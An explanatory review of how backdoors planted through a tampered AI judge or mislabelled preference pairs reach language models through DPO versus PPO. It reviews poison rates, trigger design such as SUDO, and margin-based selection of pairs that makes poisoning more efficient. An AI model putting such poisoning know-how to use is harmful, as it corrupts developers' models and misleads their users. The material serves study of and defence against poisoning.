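# Direct preference optimization and online reinforcement learning as routes for backdoors planted through an AI judge

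## How a judge's preferences reach the trained model

Preference training comes late in a language model's development, when the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. Developers use it to steer which of many possible answers the model gives. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have someone or something choose the better answer in each pair, and train the model to favor it. Paid annotators used to make these choices, but many are now made by another language model, called a judge.

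Developers use AI judges partly because AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, by the estimate of Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. In their summarization test, human evaluators compared models trained on AI or human labels with an otherwise similar model that had no preference training. They preferred the model trained on AI labels 71% of the time and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. Developers of current open models also use AI labels. The preference data for the OLMo 3 models include 125,000 pairs built with a GPT model as judge, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

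Anyone who corrupts a judge therefore gains some influence over every model trained on its verdicts. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists reinforcement learning pipelines among the high-stakes settings where developers now deploy judges. The influence can reach a model by two main routes. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the labelled pairs train the model directly. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, the model generates fresh answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Researchers disagree about which route transmits a planted habit more easily.

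### A judge with a hidden preference

An attacker could tamper with a judge that compares answers to household questions so that, whenever the prompt contains the phrase "by next Tuesday", it prefers whichever answer praises Larkfield, a fictional maker of kettles. On every other prompt, it would judge fairly.

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle by next Tuesday. One answer explains the vinegar method, while the other skips half the steps and recommends a new Larkfield kettle. The tampered judge picks the second answer, which is labelled "chosen", and the first is labelled "rejected". The prompt and the two labelled answers form a preference pair. Without the phrase "by next Tuesday" in the prompt, the same judge would have picked the first answer.

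*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two types of judge. Pairwise judges pick the better of two answers, and pointwise judges score a single answer. A pairwise verdict can be graded. Lee and colleagues, for example, used the probabilities that their judge assigned to the outputs "1" and "2" as the label, such as 60 to 40. They also ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and averaged the results, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position.

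The model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action, which here is the next piece of text. The policy starts as a copy of a reference model, and training normally keeps it close to that model. A reward model is a separate model, trained on preference pairs, that gives any answer a numerical score.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input feature, the trigger, switches on. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoored model as one that behaves normally on clean inputs and produces the attacker's chosen output when the trigger appears. In the kettle case, the judge has a backdoor from the outset. The policy may acquire one too, in which case it would recommend Larkfield to people in a hurry to get a kettle by Tuesday and give everyone else ordinary advice.

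In most published experiments, researchers plant the backdoor without a judge. They add a trigger to some prompts in an existing set of human comparisons and swap the labels on those pairs, as Rando and Tramèr (2023) did in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. One exception is *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026), in which a judge working from a biased set of instructions labels 20,000 pairs, which are then used to train policies by DPO. A swapped label has the same immediate effect on training whoever swapped it, so the label-swapping experiments are still relevant to judges, though a real judge might distribute its errors differently.

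Researchers give the size of such an attack as a poison rate, the share of a training set that someone has tampered with. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing which set it refers to and how large that set is. When Sanderson and colleagues poison 2% of the refusal examples in their instruction data, they alter 90 of 4,500 examples, which is less than 0.4% of the full instruction set of 24,500. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses 42,537 preference pairs, so a 0.5% poison rate is roughly 212 pairs. It also matters whether the attacker picks pairs at random (random poisoning) or picks those that influence training most (selected poisoning).

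### From pairs to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to verdicts. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable, which means minimising

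$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)\right]$$

averaged over all pairs, with $y^{+}$ the chosen answer and $y^{-}$ the rejected one. On the tampered judge's data, a reward model lowers this loss by scoring Larkfield answers higher when the phrase is present and judging on quality when it is absent. That is how the trigger enters the reward model.

PPO then trains the policy, written $\pi$, against those scores:

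$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The expression $y\sim\pi$ means that the answers come from the policy itself. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each of the policy's own answers, take the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model; KL is the average of these logs. Beta sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and because without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

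Choosing discrete words is not a differentiable step, so PPO works by trial. It samples answers from the policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score higher than expected, while limiting how much a single update can change the policy. Answers that the policy never samples are never scored, so if it never mentions Larkfield during training, the reward for answers that do has no direct effect on it.

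DPO starts from the same objective and removes the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues begin with a known result: for any reward, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward.

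The effect of a difference in reward depends heavily on beta. Suppose the reference model praises Larkfield in 1% of its answers to prompts with the phrase, and the reward model scores every such answer one point higher than the rest. The optimal policy then praises Larkfield about 7% of the time with beta at 0.5, and more than 99% of the time with beta at 0.1, a common setting for DPO. If the reference model gave such answers a probability of exactly zero, their probability would stay at zero whatever the reward, because the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities.

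The optimum contains $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which no one can compute. The derivation gets rid of it in three steps. Take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Next, recall that the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is identical for both answers and cancels. Finally, put what remains into the reward loss, with the policy in training in place of the unknown optimum:

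$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO's loss is the reward model's loss with the policy in place of the reward model. An answer's score is beta times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger when the policy ranks the pair opposite to its label. At the first step the policy equals the reference model, so every score is zero and every pair, honest or tampered, has the same weight. If training on the honest pairs later makes the policy prefer plain kettle advice everywhere, it will rank the tampered pairs opposite to their labels, and their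 weight will rise. The reward model's loss weights pairs in the same way, so the weighting alone does not make DPO more exposed than online reinforcement learning.

The derivation implies that DPO and online reinforcement learning lead to the same policy, given the same pairs, the same beta and perfect training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO's way of writing the reward can express any reward that a Bradley–Terry reward model can. In theory, then, a trigger that survives one route also survives the other. Any difference in practice has to come from departures from these ideal conditions: limited data, training that stops early, a reward model that must score answers unlike those it was trained on, and a policy that samples only a small fraction of what it could write.

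### Two choices behind the names

Choosing between DPO and PPO involves more than one decision. One is whether to train on a fixed collection of answers or on new ones from the current policy. Another is whether the policy learns directly from the judge's verdicts or from a reward model trained to imitate them. The usual versions of DPO and PPO differ in both respects, so a comparison between them cannot separate the effects of the two differences.

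Two newer designs separate these choices. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the DPO loss but replaces the fixed pairs with new ones. At each step the current policy writes two answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the pair goes straight into a DPO update. The other design is reinforcement learning on the judge's own scores. Lee and colleagues asked a judge to rate each answer from 1 to 10, then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, and used the result as the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does much the same with a scale from 0 to 9.

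| Method | Answers used to train the policy | How the verdict acts on the policy | When the judge works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Fixed, collected beforehand | Directly, through labelled pairs | Once, before training |
| PPO on a reward model | Fresh from the policy | Through a reward model trained on labelled pairs | Once, before the reward model's training |
| Online DPO with AI feedback | Fresh from the policy | Directly, through new labelled pairs | At every step |
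| Reinforcement learning on a judge's scores | Fresh from the policy | Directly, as a numerical reward | At every step |

The last column matters for a tampered judge. In the first two rows, the judge's influence ends when labelling ends, and someone could in principle inspect the pairs before any policy trains on them. In the other two, the judge keeps responding to whatever the policy produces. PPO on a reward model has another weakness, which Lee and colleagues call staleness. The reward model learned from older answers and has to score newer ones that drift away from them. With the kettle judge, the trigger fades at this stage unless the reward model recognises praise of Larkfield in wordings absent from its training pairs.

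Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested another mixture in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They ran DPO on fresh answers ranked by a reward model, and varied how often the answers were refreshed. They compared it with GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each answer by how far it beats the group's average. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares answers to general instructions, the starting model won 27.3% of comparisons. Standard DPO raised that to 53.2%, GRPO to 75.2% and fully online DPO to 83.1%. DPO with answers refreshed only every ten steps still reached 81.6%. Fresh answers mattered more than the choice of loss, at least for ordinary quality. The experiment involved no trigger, but it is a good reason to be careful with claims that DPO is inherently weak or PPO inherently strong.

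Beta also varies across these methods. Liu and colleagues trained their policies with GRPO and by default left out the KL penalty, since adding it had not improved results. Without the penalty, the objective no longer ties the policy to its reference model, so the arithmetic of the 1% example doesn't apply. Exposure to the attack depends more on the source of the reward than on the algorithm. Sanderson and colleagues point out that GRPO with rule-based rewards, such as checking a sum against a known answer, uses no preference labels that an attacker could corrupt. When a judge supplies the reward, as in Liu and colleagues' work, an attacker could again corrupt the reward through the judge.

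### Triggers in the prompt and triggers in the answer

The kettle judge reacts to a phrase in the prompt. A policy that learns to connect the phrase with the behaviour the judge prefers has a true backdoor, because anyone who types the phrase switches the behaviour on. The policy can learn this only if some of its training prompts contain the phrase. In standard DPO they always do, because the tampered pairs include their prompts. In PPO the developer chooses the prompts, so Rando and Tramèr assume that those used to train the reward model are used again in the PPO stage.

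A judge can also react to something in the answer. For example, a judge might give top marks to any answer containing the word "splendid", whatever the question. A policy trained on those verdicts will tend to use the word everywhere. That is a conspicuous tic rather than a backdoor in the policy, because no input feature turns it on. The judge still has a hidden trigger, which the policy has learned to include in its answers. How well the policy learns this also depends on whether the word appears in the fixed pairs or in the policy's own samples.

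Tong and colleagues corrupted the training data of judges. They put their triggers mainly in the answers, but found triggers in the instructions just as effective. Some triggers were rare words, while others were a sentence structure or a writing style. Results about triggers in answers show how easily a judge can be fooled, but applying them to backdoors in a policy requires a further argument about what the policy would learn from those triggers.

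### Measuring whether the trigger came through

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts on which the trained model shows the planted behaviour. If 130 of 200 questions with "by next Tuesday" produce praise for Larkfield, the rate is 65%. This needs to be compared with the rate on the same questions without the phrase and the rate for a model trained on clean data. A policy that praises Larkfield 65% of the time with or without the phrase is biased but has no backdoor. Measuring the rate also requires deciding what counts as a success, which Sanderson and colleagues did by reading the answers. Tong and colleagues use the same term for the share of cases in which a corrupted judge gives its top score, so their figures can't be compared with rates for a trained policy.

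The common alternative is to score answers with a second reward model trained on unpoisoned pairs. Rando and Tramèr generated answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and had a clean reward model score both sets. They removed the trigger from the prompts before scoring so that any gap reflected only the answers. Pathmanathan and colleagues call this gap a poison score, and they also had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. The two methods broadly agreed. In *AdvBDGen* (2024), which used DPO to train models on flipped pairs, clean-reward scores, GPT-4 scores and attack success rates also followed similar trends.

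A score gap captures differences in degree that a count misses. Sanderson and colleagues found settings where two models had similar success rates but one gave clearly more harmful triggered answers. But the gap has no natural unit and no agreed threshold for a successful attack, and an average can hide a few extreme answers among many harmless ones. The gap also reflects only what the clean reward model was trained to detect. A model trained on harmlessness suits most of these experiments, because they plant harmful answers, but it might give a top score to an answer that recommends a Larkfield kettle.

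## The view that PPO filters out most planted triggers

The belief that PPO stops most triggers goes back to a 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr. They corrupted a reward model with about two hundred tampered pairs, but needed about ten times as many to plant the same behaviour in the policy. Later researchers reused their data and method. Pathmanathan and colleagues used them to test DPO, and *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment* extends the attack to DPO and several related methods.

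The imagined attacker is a human annotator who mislabels some of the preference pairs, and no AI judge took part. Every poison rate below is the share of preference pairs that are mislabeled.

### The attack and the data

The annotator writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to the end of each, and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The aim is a universal backdoor: after training, the word should make the model give harmful answers to any request, even on topics the attacker never touched. Rando and Tramèr compare this backdoor to "sudo", the command that gives a Unix user administrator's powers, and they used SUDO as their main trigger. Earlier attacks on language models had narrower goals, such as making a model generate negative text about one chosen name.

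Collecting new human comparisons would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the annotator by editing the harmless-base part of an existing dataset from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers tried to draw harmful replies out of Anthropic's models, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more harmful one. The published pairs label the safer reply as chosen. Rando and Tramèr tampered with a random share of the roughly 42,500 pairs.

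Training then had three stages, starting from Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B):

1. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the chosen answers directly. This stage used Anthropic's helpfulness data as well as the harmlessness data, and it included the tampered pairs.
2. Reward-model training on the harmlessness pairs. Each reward model was a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single score.
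3. PPO on the same prompts, with SUDO still attached to the tampered ones. To save computing costs, every policy trained against a 7B reward model, even the 13B policies.

### A reward model that is easy to corrupt

To test the reward models, Rando and Tramèr appended SUDO to the prompts of about 2,200 held-out pairs and measured how often each model still scored the safer answer higher. A low rate means the attack worked. The rate was 73.3% for an untampered 7B reward model and 42.5% for one trained with 0.5% of its pairs (212) poisoned.

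| Poison rate (share of preference pairs) | Random pairs, 7B | Random pairs, 13B | Most harmful pairs, 7B | Pairs on one topic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 76.3% | – | – |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 31.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% | 26.9% | – |

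The lowest score to expect from the 7B model is 26.7%, because a reward model that reversed all its rankings when the trigger was present would get right only the pairs it used to get wrong. At 5% poison the reversal is therefore almost complete. At 0.5% it is about two-thirds complete, and the model still ranks the safer answer first in more than four out of ten pairs. "Easy to corrupt" is a fair description of the reward model, but at the lowest poison rates the reward that PPO receives is inconsistent.

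Accuracy on pairs without the trigger stayed at about 74% throughout, so a developer running ordinary tests would have noticed nothing. Six other trigger strings, including a single dollar sign, gave similar results.

Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, so Rando and Tramèr also looked at the margin between the two scores. When SUDO was added, an untampered model kept its wide margins in favour of the safer answer. As the poison rate rose, the model came to favour the harmful answer most strongly on the pairs where it had been surest of the safer one. This shift continued at rates where accuracy had almost stopped falling.

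Rando and Tramèr also tried selecting the pairs rather than drawing them at random. In one version, they used a clean reward model to find the conversations with the widest gap between the harmless and the harmful answer, and tampered only with those. At a 0.5% poisoning rate this did worse than random choice, leaving accuracy at 49.1% compared with 42.5% for random choice. At 3% it did better, with 29.0% compared with 38.2%. Rando and Tramèr judged the two strategies very close overall. Each figure comes from a single trained model, and the 13B results vary by a couple of points from one rate to the next, so the small differences in the table mean little. The nine-point gap at 3% is less likely to be noise, though it had vanished by 5%. In DPO, by contrast, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that selecting pairs made poisoning far more efficient.

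### What reached the policy

The results after PPO look quite different. Using clean-reward scores, Rando and Tramèr found no general backdoor below a poison rate of 5%. At 5% it appeared in both the 7B and the 13B policy, and at 10% it was stronger. (Others quote the threshold a little lower. Pathmanathan and colleagues give it as at least 4%.)

The published samples show the change. One test prompt asks for ways to steal clothes from the shop where the user works. At 4% poison, the 7B policy tells the user not to steal, whether or not SUDO follows the question. At 5%, the 13B policy answers the triggered version by suggesting that the user wear the clothes out of the store. At 10%, it agrees but gives little help, replying "Sure thing!" as it does to several other triggered requests.

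Average scores on prompts without the trigger held steady as the poison rate rose, and Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the backdoor would be hard to notice. But in the samples, policies trained at a 10% poison rate answered most untriggered requests with only three dots. There is no reason for a reward model trained on harmlessness to give these replies a low score, though a user would notice them at once.

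The best evidence that PPO itself blocks triggers comes from raising the poison rate from 4% to 5%. The 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs barely changes, from 30.4% to 28.2%, yet the policy trained at 4% has no general backdoor and the one trained at 5% does. A reward model can thus be almost fully reversed without giving the policy a general backdoor. Rando and Tramèr point out that a higher poison rate both makes the reward model more confident in its reversed verdicts and puts more triggered prompts into PPO, about 2,130 at 5% compared with 1,700 at 4%. Their design can't separate these two effects.

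With a second pass through the PPO prompts, the attack succeeded at a 3% poison rate, though less strongly than at 5% with one pass. Two passes at 3% expose the policy to triggered prompts about 2,550 times, compared with 2,130 times in one pass at 5%. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poison rate matters more than the number of exposures. The result also means that the 5% threshold is specific to one pass with these settings, and longer training lowers it.

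In another variation they tampered only with conversations about murder. At 3% the attack worked on prompts about murder but spread poorly to other harmful topics. The reward model trained on the same kind of data did generalise from murder to harmful requests at large. Its accuracy with the trigger was 30.2% on test pairs covering all topics, which is close to full reversal. A plausible reason for the difference is that the policy saw SUDO only in prompts about murder during PPO, so it never received the reversed reward on other topics.

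They also suspected that training on harmlessness alone might teach the policy to refuse everything, which would hide a backdoor. Adding helpfulness data to the reward model and to PPO, again at 3%, did not change how far the backdoor spread.

In a last comparison, Rando and Tramèr trained 7B models by supervised fine-tuning only, without a reward model or PPO, on data with 5% and 10% poison, the rates at which the full attack succeeds. SUDO did not unlock harmful answers to unseen prompts. They infer that PPO makes the backdoor universal. If so, a trigger is harder to plant through PPO but applies more widely once planted. The inference may depend on the data, because Sanderson and colleagues planted a strong backdoor by supervised fine-tuning alone. They replaced refusals with fully harmful answers, whereas the two replies in a harmless-base pair often differ only slightly.

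PPO transmits a trigger very well when the poison rate is high enough. For a public contest in finding backdoors, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024, *Competition Report*) trained five 7B policies by the same procedure at a poison rate of 25%, each with its own trigger. A clean reward model gave the policies average scores between 1.9 and 3.3 without the trigger and between −5.1 and −12.1 with it. Some of one policy's harmful behaviour did not depend on its exact trigger, since random strings also lowered its average score from 2.8 to −0.5.

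### Why a second stage might block a trigger

Rando and Tramèr give two explanations. The first is that an attacker has less control in PPO than in supervised fine-tuning, where they can supply both the prompt and the harmful answer to imitate. In PPO, the attacker supplies only prompts and can affect the answers and their scores only indirectly, through labels on older answers that someone else's model wrote.

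A rough calculation shows how this could stop a trigger. Suppose that early in PPO the policy gives harmful answers to one request in ten, and that it writes one answer per prompt. With 212 triggered prompts, it produces about 21 harmful answers for the corrupted reward to reinforce. With 2,130, it produces about 213. Meanwhile, the policy is rewarded for harmless answers on the 40,000 or so ordinary prompts. Triggered prompts differ from these by a single word, so the policy increasingly refuses them too, and the harmful answers that the attacker needs become rarer with every update. The policy has to learn the backdoor before those answers disappear. DPO has no such time limit, because every tampered pair already contains a harmful answer labelled as chosen.

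This account fits the results well. It explains why a nearly reversed reward model can have no visible effect, why a second pass helps, and why a backdoor trained on one topic mostly stays within that topic. But Rando and Tramèr did not test it directly, which would require either holding the reward model fixed while varying the number of triggered prompts or counting the harmful answers sampled during training.

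Theory supports part of the argument. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that a swapped label shifts reward model training in much the same way as it shifts DPO training. The shift acts directly on the policy in DPO, but with a reward model its effect on the policy also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the KL penalty and the kind of policy in use. A guarantee about the corrupted reward therefore doesn't carry over to the policy, so an attacker can't predict the outcome, though this doesn't mean the attack will fail.

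Another theoretical result points in the opposite direction. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derived bounds on how many preference pairs an attacker must add to force a learner towards a chosen target policy. Their results suggest that the farther the target is from the reference model, the more DPO tends to stay near the reference model under attack, compared with training through a reward model. The two-stage route can therefore be the more exposed one. Their idealised setting assumes that rewards and policies have a simple mathematical form, that the attacker can compose almost any pair, and that the learner always finds the exact best policy for the reward it has learned. The last assumption matters most here, because such a learner doesn't need to sample a harmful answer to learn to produce it. The result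 is therefore compatible with the idea that sampling does the filtering, but it is evidence against the idea that having two stages is protective in itself.

The second explanation is that preference training tolerates noisy labels, and so tolerates malicious ones. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons and did not screen workers for label quality. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels in the wider Anthropic dataset at 39%. A method that learns anything useful from such data must be averaging out many mistakes.

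This explanation is weaker than the first. Tampered labels all accompany the same word and push in the same direction, so they don't partly cancel as honest mistakes scattered across all kinds of prompts do. The reward model was also sensitive to the tampering, since 212 pairs were enough to reverse most of its rankings on triggered prompts. The trigger was lost during PPO, which uses scores rather than labels. Label noise could still contribute indirectly by narrowing the gaps between the reward model's scores, which would give PPO a weaker training signal.

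### How far the result extends

Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that all their evidence rests on one dataset, whose answers came from Anthropic's models, while the policies trained with PPO were Llama 2 models. The reward model therefore had to recognise harmful answers in a style it had not trained on, which may have made PPO look more resistant than it is. They expect that the attack might behave differently in a live system, where developers would collect comparisons of the policy's own answers and an attacker could adapt the prompts to the model under attack.

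Two of their assumptions help the attacker: nobody checks the labels for tampering, and the developer reuses the reward model's prompts in PPO.

The training was also fragile. Some runs collapsed into very short, empty replies or very long, rambling ones. To limit this, the researchers added examples of broken text to the reward model's data as rejected answers, and adjusted the KL penalty and the length of training. A second pass turned a failure at 3% into a success, so other adjustments might also move the threshold, and the 5% figure is best read as a rough level for one setup.

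Applying this view to a judge takes some care, because Rando and Tramèr's annotator writes the triggered prompts and a judge cannot write prompts. A tampered judge that labels the whole dataset would swap the labels on every pair where the trigger makes a difference, so the poison rate could not exceed the share of prompts that contain the trigger. That share would probably be far below 5% for a phrase like "by next Tuesday", but it could be far above 5% for a common word or a writing style. The argument about control applies only where a separate reward model stands between the judge and the policy.

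It is also unsettled how much the attack depends on the supervised stage. In the main runs, the supervised data included the tampered pairs, so each policy had already been trained to imitate harmful answers to triggered prompts before PPO began. Rando and Tramèr state in a footnote that the attack also works when the supervised data are clean, but they give no figures. In 2026, Sanderson and colleagues used the same preference data and reused prompts, and found that poisoning the reward model alone had almost no effect, even at 5%. If they are right, the backdoors that Rando and Tramèr saw at 5% depended partly on supervised fine-tuning, and PPO on its own blocks more than the 2023 figures suggest.

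## The view that DPO passes triggers on from very little poison

Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that DPO, which has no sampling stage where a trigger could fade, is vulnerable to very small amounts of poisoned data. In the AAAI version of their paper, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), they write that poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs is enough to elicit harmful answers, compared with at least 4% for PPO. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the same rate, about 212 pairs, corrupted the reward model but did not give the policy a general backdoor.

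The 0.5% figure applies only when the attacker chooses which pairs to tamper with. Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO and PPO about equally vulnerable with randomly picked pairs, so the case for DPO's special weakness depends on targeted selection. As in the PPO experiments, the researchers added the triggers and swapped the labels themselves, without an AI judge, and poison rates are shares of the preference pairs.

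### How the attack chooses its pairs

Pathmanathan and colleagues took their data and basic attack, a universal backdoor, from Rando and Tramèr. They tried the attack on Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters each. They trained each model with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO with beta set to 0.1. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute training method that leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones.

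To select pairs, they first trained a policy by DPO on the untampered data. They then computed each pair's margin, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, using scores as defined in the DPO loss. They tampered with the pairs with the largest margins and trained a new policy on the resulting dataset.

The reason for preferring these pairs lies in DPO's gradient, which determines how each update changes the policy. With $m$ for the margin, the gradient is

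$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y^{+}\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y^{-}\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The difference in the inner brackets pushes the policy towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight, a number between 0 and 1. If the policy already prefers the chosen answer by a margin of 3, the weight is about 0.05 and the pair has little effect on training. Swapping the labels changes the margin to −3 and raises the weight to 0.95. For a pair with a margin of 0.2, a swap raises the weight only from 0.45 to 0.55.

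In a real training run, these differences take time to appear because all pairs start with equal weight. The selected pairs gain extra weight only after the honest pairs have moved the policy towards safer answers.

### What half a percent achieves

The table shows results after five epochs, or passes through the data. Each cell gives the result for random poisoning first and selected poisoning second. The score gap is how much lower a clean reward model rates the answers when the trigger is present.

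| Poison rate (share of preference pairs) | Llama 2, GPT-4 harm rating | Llama 2, score gap | Mistral, score gap | Gemma, score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 / 2.28 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.37 / 0.08 | – |
| 0.5% | 2.26 / 3.42 | 0.08 / 2.46 | 0.14 / 1.62 | −0.12 / 2.49 |
| 1% | 2.20 / 3.46 | 0.36 / 2.95 | 0.58 / 4.57 | 1.80 / 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.43 / 4.24 | 3.02 / 5.55 | 3.01 / 6.22 | 5.25 / 5.98 |
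| 5% | 2.93 / 4.32 | 4.26 / 5.80 | 3.57 / 6.85 | 6.27 / 7.23 |

On GPT-4's scale, 1 is a refusal and 2 is a warning or harmless general information. A 3 means the model engages with the request without due caution, a 4 means it produces plainly prohibited content, and a 5 means it does everything the user asked. At 0.5%, random poisoning leaves Llama 2 at 2.26, no higher than at 0.1%. Selected poisoning raises the score to 3.42, a partial effect that is about the same as random poisoning at 4% to 5% and well below the 4.32 that selected poisoning reaches at 5%.

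The score gaps give weaker support to the 0.5% claim. Selected poisoning at 0.5% produces a smaller gap than random poisoning at 4% in all three models, and in Mistral and Gemma the gap is only about half as large. At 1%, selected poisoning comes close to random poisoning at 4% in Llama 2 and Gemma, and in Mistral it does better than random poisoning at 5%. Selection therefore reduces the poison needed by a factor of about four across the three models. The tenfold reduction appears only in GPT-4's ratings of Llama 2.

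The models also differ in how easily they are poisoned. With 4% random poisoning, Gemma's score gap is more than two points wider than Mistral's, a larger difference than selection makes for Mistral at 0.5%. Random poisoning works so well on Gemma that selection adds little at the higher rates.

Small differences in the table are probably noise. For example, Llama 2's harm rating under random poisoning drops by half a point between 4% and 5%, while its score gap widens. The effect of selection at 0.5% is larger than that drop and appears in every model, so it is unlikely to be noise.

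The number of epochs matters too. After two epochs at 0.5%, Llama 2 had a harm rating of 2.09 with selected poisoning and 1.99 with random poisoning. Over the next three epochs, the rating for selected poisoning rose to 2.61, 2.96 and 3.42. Mistral also showed no benefit from selection after two epochs at this rate, though Gemma's score gap had already reached 2.65. A developer who stopped after two epochs would have seen almost no effect in Llama 2 or Mistral. The late rise is consistent with the weights, but repeated exposure to the same pairs could also produce it.

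The comparison with PPO is uneven because Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold came from poisoning randomly chosen examples and training for one pass with PPO, while the 0.5% figure came from poisoning selected examples and training for five passes with DPO.

### What the attacker has to know

Selecting which pairs to poison requires far more knowledge than mislabelling them. The attacker needs the clean dataset and a copy of the target model already trained on it, and a paid annotator would normally have neither. A tampered judge that labels one pair at a time doesn't have access to the ranking either.

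An attacker without access to the target model might rank the pairs with an openly available one. Pathmanathan and colleagues checked how much the rankings from different models agree. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, or roughly 47 of 212. Llama 2 shared almost none with either. They did not test whether poison chosen for one model works on another.

They also tried more elaborate ways of choosing pairs. One method picked the pairs whose gradients were most closely aligned with the average gradient of the whole dataset. This worked better than random choice but worse than choosing by margin alone. Using it to filter a larger set of high-margin pairs made the results worse, with Mistral's score gap falling from 1.62 to 0.55 at 0.5% poisoning. Spreading the selected pairs evenly across topics made no clear difference.

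Later work suggests that attackers can do better than ranking pairs one by one. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) describes a method that evaluates a set of poisoned examples as a whole, because examples can strengthen or weaken each other's effect. In three backdoor settings with Llama 3 8B, it raised the attack success rate by an average of 30 percentage points over the strongest methods that rank examples individually. Each poisoned example paired a trigger with a target behaviour, so the result concerns backdoor data in general and may not carry over to preference pairs. If it does, the figures from 2025 understate how much attackers can gain by selecting examples.

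### Attacks without a trigger, and the role of beta

Pathmanathan and colleagues also swapped labels without adding a trigger, to see whether they could make a model harmful on every prompt. This was much harder. In Mistral, even randomly chosen pairs with a trigger did more damage than selected pairs without one. Without a trigger, they had to swap the labels on about 25% of the pairs, or more than 10,000, even when they selected which pairs to swap. That had about the same effect as swapping 50% at random, the point at which the labels carry no information on average.

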